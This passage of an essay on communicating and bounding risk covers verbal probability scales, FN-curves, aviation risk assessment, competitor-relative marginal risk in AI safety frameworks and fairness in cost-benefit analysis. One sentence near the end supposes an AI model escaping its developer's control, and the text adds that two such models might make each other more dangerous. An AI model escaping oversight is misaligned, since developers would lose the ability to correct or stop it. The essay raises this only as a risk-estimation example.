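A weak measurement can still be useful, because it takes far less evidence to show that a system is dangerous than to show that it is very safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a freely available driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Even if that measurement were ten times too high, the system would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver, and nobody should put it on public roads.

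According to Barrett and colleagues, developers with limited evidence can claim with little confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, or claim with more confidence that the chance of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is no more than some percentage. A reader can compare the second claim with her own threshold, even though it sounds worse.

This often produces disappointing figures, as critics of numbers point out. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when a probabilistic argument reveals limited grounds for confidence before a system enters use, this is "a benefit, not a defect". They thought regulators could sometimes set a less demanding requirement for a system's early life. The public could then debate whether to accept the extra risk, and engineers would not have to claim more than their evidence could prove.

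For the most extreme harms, a loose bound may show only that the question is still open. If a life is valued at $10 million, a product that is worth $1 billion more than the next best option and could kill all eight billion people has a threshold of one in 80 million. In Ord and colleagues' example, an argument calculates a risk of one in a billion, but the total risk is one in a million once possible flaws in the argument are included. That total is 80 times the threshold, yet a regulator who saw only the calculated figure would approve the product because that figure is below the threshold.

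## How readers understand words and numbers about risk

A bound that the evidence supports can still mislead if readers take it to mean something else. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies told the government that it should consider an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (not the Kent who criticised the collider bounds) recalls answering that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

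The board members had agreed on a phrase but not on how likely an attack was. Precautions that would cost $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of losses in an attack are worth taking if the chance of attack is above one in three, so the members who put that chance at 20% and 80% would have given the government opposite advice.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart matching phrases to odds. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They started again from the odds and kept five grades, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). Kent wanted to reserve "possible", unmodified, for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing the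 chart in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

### Printing the range beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale of this kind. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "unlikely" means below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers follow the scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and say what probability its authors had meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, others could open the IPCC's table at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range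 beside the word in every sentence.

When the text used the IPCC's probability terms without numerical ranges, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside the official ranges. A quarter of these readers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Letting readers look up the table of official ranges helped only a little. Printing the range beside each term cut the share of estimates outside the official ranges to 41%, and the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%.

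That is still a poor result, because more than half of the people who had just seen a range of under 10% gave a higher figure. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. For example, volunteers had to interpret a statement that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the Illinois test with 25 samples in 24 countries. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, writes that the public in every sample read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the ranges helped in all the languages. He recommends giving a range with every probability word and letting authors narrow it when they have good evidence.

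He also wants the IPCC to move its cut-offs closer to ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) derives such a scale from readers' interpretations. Cut-offs based on American answers matched about 40% of British and Australian readings, against 26% for the IPCC's. The change is sensible for a word like "likely", but it would not work for very small risks, because people read even the words meant for the smallest probabilities as quite large ones.

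### "Common" and "rare" on a medicine leaflet

Since 1998, European guidelines have assigned numerical bands to five words for the frequency of side effects. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret words like these and which formats they prefer. The table compares the official bands with lay people's average interpretations.

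| Word | Official frequency | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | At least 10% | 60% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% |

Readers on average overestimated the risk meant by "rare" by a factor of at least 100, and they hardly distinguished "common" from "very common". Individual estimates for "rare" ranged from 0% to 80%.

An error of this size can change a decision. If a "rare" side effect would cost a patient $1,000 and affects at most one person in 1,000, it adds at most $1 to the expected cost of the medicine. A patient who reads "rare" as 10% will put that added cost at $100 and may refuse a treatment worth $50 to her.

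Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, suspect that no word can convey the frequency of a rare side effect. They cite a study in which patients took "almost never" to mean 9.9% and "rarely" to mean 7.5%. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants started from the number instead, and only 24% chose "rare", the official word for a side effect that affects one person in 4,000.

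Numbers convey risk better than words. Büchter and colleagues combined ten randomised trials in which some people read a leaflet with words and others read the same leaflet with figures. Those who read words estimated the risk of "common" side effects about 35 percentage points higher than those who saw figures, and the risk of "rare" ones about ten points higher. People who saw figures were also more satisfied with the leaflet and more willing to take the medicine. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues found, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words, although doctors sometimes avoid numbers because they think patients dislike them.

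An AI developer that rates a risk "very low" without giving a range therefore can't expect the public to know what the phrase means. The medicine studies suggest that many people would take it to mean a far higher probability than the developer intended. If so, publishing a number would be in the developer's interest. But readers might not misread "very low risk" in the same way as "rare", because "rare" describes how often something happens, while "very low risk" may also cover how bad it would be.

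### Numbers that readers get wrong

Figures reduce misunderstanding but do not eliminate it. In the trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed, only 9% to 50% of the people who had just read a figure gave the correct probability when asked. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a trial with 120 patients taking statins. Those who saw the word "rare" put the risk at 18% on average, and those who saw the numerical equivalent put it at 2.1%. The second estimate is much closer, but it is still more than 20 times the top of the official band for "rare". A few very high guesses could account for much of this gap, since one answer of 100% among 50 patients would raise the average by two points.

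People have particular trouble telling one very small probability from another. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman described a chemical plant to volunteers and gave them different figures for the yearly risk of death. Those who read "one in 100,000" found the plant about as dangerous as those who read "one in ten million", though someone whose threshold is one in a million should reject the first risk and accept the second. Volunteers could tell the plants apart when the researchers added detailed comparisons with the risk of driving on different roads, which is a good reason to include a baseline in a safety claim.

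A comparison can also mislead if it leaves out the absolute risk. In 1995, news reports and warning letters to British doctors said that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of blood clots. Büchter and colleagues note that the increase was only 0.014 percentage points, or about one more woman in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions.

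Readers also often react to the number of victims and overlook the size of the group they come from. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. The way a risk is expressed also affects professionals. In a study that Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, 41% of psychiatrists and psychologists refused to discharge a patient when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when the same risk was given as a 20% chance.

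A developer can reduce this problem by using one denominator throughout. Readers can compare 50 in 10,000 with 2 in 10,000 more easily than one in 200 with one in 5,000.

### Why a worse outcome sounds more likely

A reader's estimate of a probability can also depend on how bad the outcome is. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which readers estimated the probability of a rise in sea level described as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their estimates were higher if the rise would make an island disappear than if high cliffs protected the island.

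One explanation is that people allow for the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a flood lies between 10% and 30%, with every value in between equally plausible. If guessing too low is nine times as harmful as guessing too high by the same amount, her best single estimate is 28%, rather than the midpoint of 20%, even though 28% has a 90% chance of being too high. Her estimate should be higher in the range if the flood would be worse.

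Liefgreen and colleagues found a similar effect in people who issue warnings. In two studies with 363 participants, weather forecasters and scientists in Southeast Asia read about a coming event and the numerical likelihood of its impact. They then chose a warning from a grid with separate scales for likelihood and severity. Overall, they chose a higher likelihood for severe impacts than for minor ones, even though the stated probability was the same and they could show the severity on its own scale. In the main study, the effect was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, though it appeared in all four countries when the researchers used the forecasters' own ratings of severity.

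Research on medicine leaflets suggests a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Andreadis and colleagues report that people read "rare" as 10% on average for a severe side effect and 14% for a mild one. Patients may assume that severe side effects are less frequent, as they often are. Both tendencies could affect how people read a claim about a catastrophe. Someone who hears that the risk of an engineered pandemic is "very low" might raise her estimate because the outcome is terrible, or lower it because nothing like it has happened before. A developer can't predict which, and findings about side effects and storms are a weak guide to how people would read a claim about millions of deaths.

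The shift also leads to double counting. Suppose a reader treats a one in 10,000 chance as one in 1,000 because a million people might die. If she then multiplies by a million deaths, she counts the severity twice and expects 1,000 deaths instead of 100. Stating a number doesn't fully prevent this, because earlier studies that Liefgreen and colleagues cite found the effect with percentages and ratios too. If the claim gives separate bounds for the probability and the damage, she can at least see which of the two she has changed.

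### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may worry that an honest range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The verbal warning cut the average score for trust in the figure from 4.5 to 3.5. With the range, the score was 4.3, not a statistically significant drop.

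Across the four experiments, numerical ranges slightly lowered trust in the number and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Verbal warnings lowered both, and they lowered trust in the number more than three times as much as ranges did. The researchers then tested 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article and found that adding a range to the unemployment rate made no detectable difference to trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for Covid-19 figures in a survey of 10,519 people.

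These experiments concerned present facts, and most of the ranges were fairly narrow. The widest ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13, and it did not significantly reduce trust when the central estimate appeared with it. A developer's honest range for the chance of a catastrophe might span a factor of 1,000. Older research on environmental health risks is more relevant but less reassuring. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25% to 49% of participants in this research saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

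### A scale for very small risks

The experiments give good support for printing a numerical range beside a probability word every time it appears, but less support for keeping the word. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies that compared numbers alone with numbers plus words. One found mixed evidence that adding words raised people's expectations of side effects, and the other found none.

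If a developer describes a risk with both a word and a number, the number should probably come first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". Unlike readers who saw the number first, those who saw the word first tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as though "unlikely" meant that something would never happen.

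Existing scales would be little use for the worst harms. The American intelligence scale that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) examine in *Verbal probabilities* puts "very unlikely" at 5% to 20%. On the IPCC's scale, one in 200 and one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely". The European medicine scale goes lower, but its last grade covers everything below one in 10,000. Aviation's "extremely improbable" corresponds to about one in a billion per flight hour, but that is a single limit, not a scale. An AI developer would need to define several grades below one in 10,000 and write something like "between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year (very low)".

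Few of these studies tested regulators or company boards, who have more time than a patient reading a leaflet and can ask the developer what a phrase means. But experts may still interpret a phrase differently, as the members of Kent's board did with one they had approved themselves. A developer could repeat Kent's test in a few minutes by asking everyone who approves a risk report to write down, separately, what probability they think "very low" means.

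## Whose decisions count, and how the damage is added up

Two people who agree on the size of a risk can rightly make different decisions about it. Suppose the shuttles provide a billion rides a year nationwide, each with a one in a hundred million chance of killing the passenger. The commuter who values the ride at $10 still boards, because the risk costs her only 10 cents. The national regulator expects ten deaths a year. A redesign that halved them for $20 million a year would save five lives a year, worth $50 million, so the regulator should require it. If fares rose to cover the redesign, each passenger would still gain about three cents a ride, too little to affect whether she boards.

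A risk too small to affect the decision to ride can still justify an improvement, as with the better sensor that British law might require. Whether it does here depends on the size of the fleet, because a redesign that is mostly new software costs about the same however many vehicles use it. In the original city, with two million rides a year, the redesign would save one life a century. Its benefits would start to cover its cost at 400 million rides a year.

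### Per ride, per lifetime or per fleet

An operator can truthfully describe the same danger in any of these ways.

| Unit | Risk of death | Expected loss at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| One ride | 1 in 100 million | 10 cents |
| One commuter for a year (500 rides) | 1 in 200,000 | $50 |
| One commuter for 40 years | 1 in 5,000 | $2,000 |
| The national fleet for a year | 10 deaths | $100 million |
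| The national fleet for 30 years | 300 deaths | $3 billion |

An operator who wants the shuttle's risk to look negligible will quote it per ride, while a campaigner will quote 300 deaths. The British regulator HSE treats a risk of one in a million per year as broadly acceptable, and the commuter's annual risk is five times that level. The risk per ride is a hundred times lower than one in a million, so someone who overlooks that HSE's figure is annual might think the shuttle passes easily.

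Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* that drivers neglect seat belts because the risk on any single trip seems too low to worry about, and that thinking about a lifetime of driving might persuade more of them to buckle up. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* puts the chance of death at about one in 4 million per trip, and the number of trips in a lifetime at about 50,000. If a belt halves the risk, it is worth $1.25 a trip, or $62,500 over a lifetime. Either figure justifies the few seconds it takes to buckle up, so the choice of unit misleads only people who round the per-trip figure down to zero.

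American aviation regulators calculate the risk to the fleet and the risk to the individual separately. When the FAA finds a fault in an airliner already in service, it estimates how many fatal accidents the fault would cause over the rest of the fleet's life if nobody fixed it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the formula as

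expected occurrences of the fault × chance that an occurrence leads to an accident × severity.

To calculate an individual's risk, the FAA uses the rate of occurrences per flight hour instead of their number. Its guidelines suggest corrective action for passenger airliners if the fleet figure exceeds 0.02 fatal accidents or the individual figure exceeds one in ten million per hour. The individual guideline protects people who fly in rare aircraft. Suppose ten old airliners have 1,000 hours each left to fly, and a fault gives each a one in a million chance per hour of a crash that kills everyone on board. The expected number of crashes is 0.01, half the fleet guideline, but each passenger's risk is ten times the individual guideline.

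The Boeing 737 MAX shows the opposite pattern. After one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA projected that without a fix to its flight control software, the fleet would have 15.4 crashes, killing 2,921 people, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the expected fleet at 4,800 aircraft and its life at 30 years. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, there would be one crash every 28 million flight hours. The projected number of crashes is 770 times the fleet guideline, but the risk per hour is about a third of the individual guideline. That risk would cost a passenger on a three-hour flight about $1.

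The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying until Boeing could fix the software, which it expected by July 2019. The House Transportation Committee called this gambling with the public's safety. But the decision covered a few hundred aircraft for about seven months, a much smaller exposure than 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. At the projected rate, a fleet of 350 would have had about a one in 46 chance of a crash in that time, or roughly four expected deaths. FAA guidelines set a maximum of three expected deaths while a fix is under way, so the decision was close even on the FAA's own projection.

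The projection was also probably far too low. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, about three months after the FAA finished its analysis. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. The projection assumed that only one pilot in 100 would react wrongly to the fault, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. If the true figure was one in ten, the risk per hour would have been one in 2.8 million, and the aircraft would have failed the individual guideline too.

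A claim's scope, like its unit, can make a risk look small. HSE's limit of one accident in 5,000 years that kills 50 or more people applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as one company's site, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line. A country with 100 chemical sites exactly at that limit should expect such an accident about once every 50 years. If ten AI developers each have ten models on the market, and each model has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the industry's risk is about one in 1,000 a year. That total matters to a government deciding whether to restrict the industry, although a customer choosing between two models can ignore the other 98.

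### Many small accidents or one large one

The claim for the invented AI model gave separate probabilities for attacks that killed more than 50, 10,000 and ten million people. With enough points like these, a developer could draw an FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The expected number of deaths per year is

F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

because an accident that kills three people adds to the first three terms and to none of the others.

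A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and the curve has to stay below it. HSE gives only one point on such a limit and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other numbers of deaths. A common form for the limit is F(N) = C/N<sup>a</sup>, where a larger value of a makes the line steeper. The table extends HSE's point with two values of a.

| Deaths, at least | Highest yearly frequency if a = 1 | If a = 2 |
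|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

If a is 1, the line allows about 0.023 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 50 to 500 people, and the same number from accidents that kill 500 to 5,000. If a is 2, it allows only a tenth as many from the larger accidents as from the smaller ones. A steep line therefore builds in an aversion to large accidents, as TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* notes, and favours designs that can't kill many people at once. Regulators' lines differ widely.

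Analysts can also build this aversion into the total. *Background information*, a set of workshop papers from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes raising the size of the harm to a power between 1.2 and 2 before multiplying it by the frequency. One accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as about 4,000 separate deaths at a power of 1.2, and as a million at a power of 2.

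It is reasonable to give large accidents some extra weight, because they can overwhelm hospitals and because the loss of a whole town is worse than the same number of deaths scattered across a country. But a regulator who gives them too much weight will let more people die. Suppose one way of transporting a chemical kills ten people a year in separate accidents, and another has a one in 1,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people at once. The expected tolls are ten deaths a year and one. Suppose the regulator scores each method by raising the number of deaths in each accident to a power, then multiplying by the expected number of such accidents a year. With a power of 1.2, the scores are 10 and about 4, so the regulator chooses the second method. With a power of 2, they are 10 and 1,000, so the regulator chooses the first, which is expected to kill nine more people a year.

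No measurement can show which power is right, so a developer who publishes only a weighted total has made a moral choice for its readers. The Swiss papers recommend a graph of frequency against consequence, which keeps the two separate. HSE's own limit also depends on a political judgement, because it is based on the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers considered just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so there is even less reason to assume it suits AI.

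### Damage with no credible limit

The rarest accidents can account for most of the harm. In the Swiss papers, Spencer Wheatley and Didier Sornette report that the two largest nuclear accidents did five times as much damage as more than 200 others combined. Leaving those two out of the record would make the average damage about six times too low. The five largest epidemics since 1900 killed 20 times as many people as all the others combined. Wheatley and Sornette add that the largest events often have special causes, so a curve fitted to the smaller ones may not predict them.

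An FN-curve shows when this happens. If a is below 1, each tenfold range of death tolls contributes more expected deaths than the range below it. At a = 0.5, for example, accidents that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people contribute about three times as many expected deaths as those that kill 1,000 to 10,000. The total then depends mostly on where the curve stops, which is the death toll of the worst possible accident. For an airliner, that is the number of people on board plus some on the ground. If a developer of frontier AI can't rule out extinction, its curve extends to everyone alive.

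The expected loss also depends on whether a reader counts future generations. HSE says there is no generally agreed weight for the fear of harming them irreversibly. In the claim for the invented AI model, the worst attacks had a probability of at most one in 100 million a year and were assumed to kill all eight billion people. They contributed 80 of the 190 expected deaths a year. If the reader also counts a trillion people who would otherwise have been born, those people add 10,000 expected lost lives a year. If she counts a thousand trillion, they add ten million. The smaller attacks still contribute 110. Nearly all of her total then comes from a guess about the future population, multiplied by a probability that nobody can check against events.

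The decision threshold, B/D, becomes correspondingly small. If each of those thousand trillion lives is worth $10 million, a product worth $5 billion a year is practically safe only if its yearly chance of causing extinction is below one in two trillion, which no developer could show.

HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". A ban on that basis avoids multiplying probability by damage, but taken literally it would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that the probability is zero. HSE also reports the opposite worry, that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases cause needless alarm and cost more than they are worth.

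If D is enormous, ordinary benefits hardly matter, and the better option is the one with the lower total chance of extinction. For example, a model might add a one in 100 million chance of extinction through engineered pandemics but remove a one in 50 million chance by speeding up vaccine development. Somebody who cared only about extinction should then want the model released. But the plausible range for either figure might span a factor of 1,000, so the comparison could easily fail to show which option is better.

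A damage bound of "at most eight billion deaths" is correct for people now alive but gives readers no new information. The developer can still state a separate probability of extinction alongside its bounds for smaller attacks. Readers who care about future generations can then decide how much weight to give that probability, and other readers can use the bounds for smaller attacks.

### Added risk and the choice of baseline

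The vaccine example compares a world with the model to a world without it. The difference is the risk the model adds, which AI developers call marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers this approach generally sensible. Marginal risk measures how much the model changes the danger, and it is usually easier to estimate than total risk. If a textbook already explains how to make a poison, a model that repeats the explanation adds little risk.

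How much risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with a person doing the same task, with the world at some earlier date, with its own previous model or with a competitor's model. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Under its framework, OpenAI might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, had a similar provision.

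The case for these provisions is that a safeguard is wasted if the people it stops can go elsewhere. A terrorist whom one chatbot refuses to help may get that help from another, in which case the careful company has spent money and lost customers without making anybody safer.

Williams and colleagues point out that this works only if several conditions hold. The company must judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards correctly, though competitors keep some safeguards secret and companies struggle to measure even their own. The terrorist must know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it easily. He must also gain nothing from using both models, although two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

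For accidents, the argument mostly fails, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose bad medical advice from a model causes one death a year per million users with weak safeguards, and one per ten million with strong ones. A careless company has 10 million users and a careful one has 90 million. Together they cause 19 deaths a year. If the careful company copies its competitor's safeguards, they cause 100, though it could still truthfully say that its model was no more dangerous than one already on the market.

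The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such independent models escapes is about 2%, and the two might make each other more dangerous.

Small increases in risk can accumulate. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 10% because they consider that too small to matter, the total ends up 2.6 times as high. Each decision looks reasonable because the increase is compared with a total that already includes the earlier ones. The least careful company can also set the standard for everyone if the others relax their safeguards to keep up. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aircraft manufacturer telling a regulator that it should be allowed to cut safety because a competitor had killed more people.

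They also describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, though exposure at any two would have been enough to give him cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its failure to protect him made no difference, because he would have become ill anyway. By this measure, none of the mines added any risk, yet the worker has cancer. Some courts would hold every owner liable.

A company has a reason to estimate the risk its own model adds, because it can't control its competitors. A government can restrict all the companies at once, so it needs an estimate of the risk from the whole industry, compared with a world in which none of the models is available. A developer that publishes only its added risk relative to competitors doesn't give the government that estimate.

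### Who bears the risk and who gains

A total can also hide an unfair division of risks and benefits, as with the power plant whose neighbours bore all the danger and got almost none of the savings. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, gives the similar example of a polluting factory in Sweden. He objects that weighing total risks against total benefits treats people as mere carriers of gains and losses. He notes that economists usually refuse to say that one person's gain makes up for another's loss, yet risk analysts routinely say so.

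Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that this right should normally give way only when the exposure is in the person's own interest. A regulator would then have to justify exposing a particular neighbour to a factory's pollution, not just show that the pollution is acceptable overall.

Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) describes two standards in American law that can require more precaution than a cost-benefit test. Some statutes require a "safe" level, at which no significant risk of devastating injury remains. Others require companies to reduce significant risks as far as they can without threatening the survival of the activity. A cost-benefit test requires no further precaution once another dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Keating thinks the stricter standards are justified because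 death and disability take away people's basic ability to act, and few benefits add as much to that ability as these harms take away.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis reply that spending beyond that point leaves people with less of what they value. Keating accepts that this is a "knockdown argument" on its own terms, but he rejects those terms because they treat society as if it were one person trading her own money against her own safety.

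Suppose a second redesign of the shuttles would cost $60 million a year, or six cents a ride, and save two more lives, worth $20 million. Under a rule that requires all feasible precautions, the industry would have to make the redesign, because it could easily afford it. A cost-benefit test would reject it. If the people at risk are the passengers, each would pay six cents for two cents' worth of safety. Most would refuse, so the cost-benefit test gives the answer they would choose for themselves. If the people at risk are pedestrians who never ride, they would want the redesign, because they would get all of the safety and pay none of the cost. Rejecting it would save passengers money at the pedestrians' expense, which is the kind of case Hansson and Keating have in mind.

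Compensation can narrow the gap. In the power plant example, 1,000 neighbours each faced an extra one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a million customers each saved $20. The customers could pay every neighbour $1,000 a year and still keep $19 each. If the neighbours freely accept, everyone expects to be better off and Hansson's objection is much weaker. A project passes a cost-benefit test if such a payment would be possible, whether or not anybody makes it.

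HSE's limits on individual risk partly answer the objection, and HSE also looks beyond averages. In the late 1990s, the average person in Great Britain had about a one in 1.5 million chance a year of dying from a domestic gas accident, below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in greater danger. If half of the deaths had fallen on 1% of the population, those people would each have faced a risk of about one in 30,000 a year.
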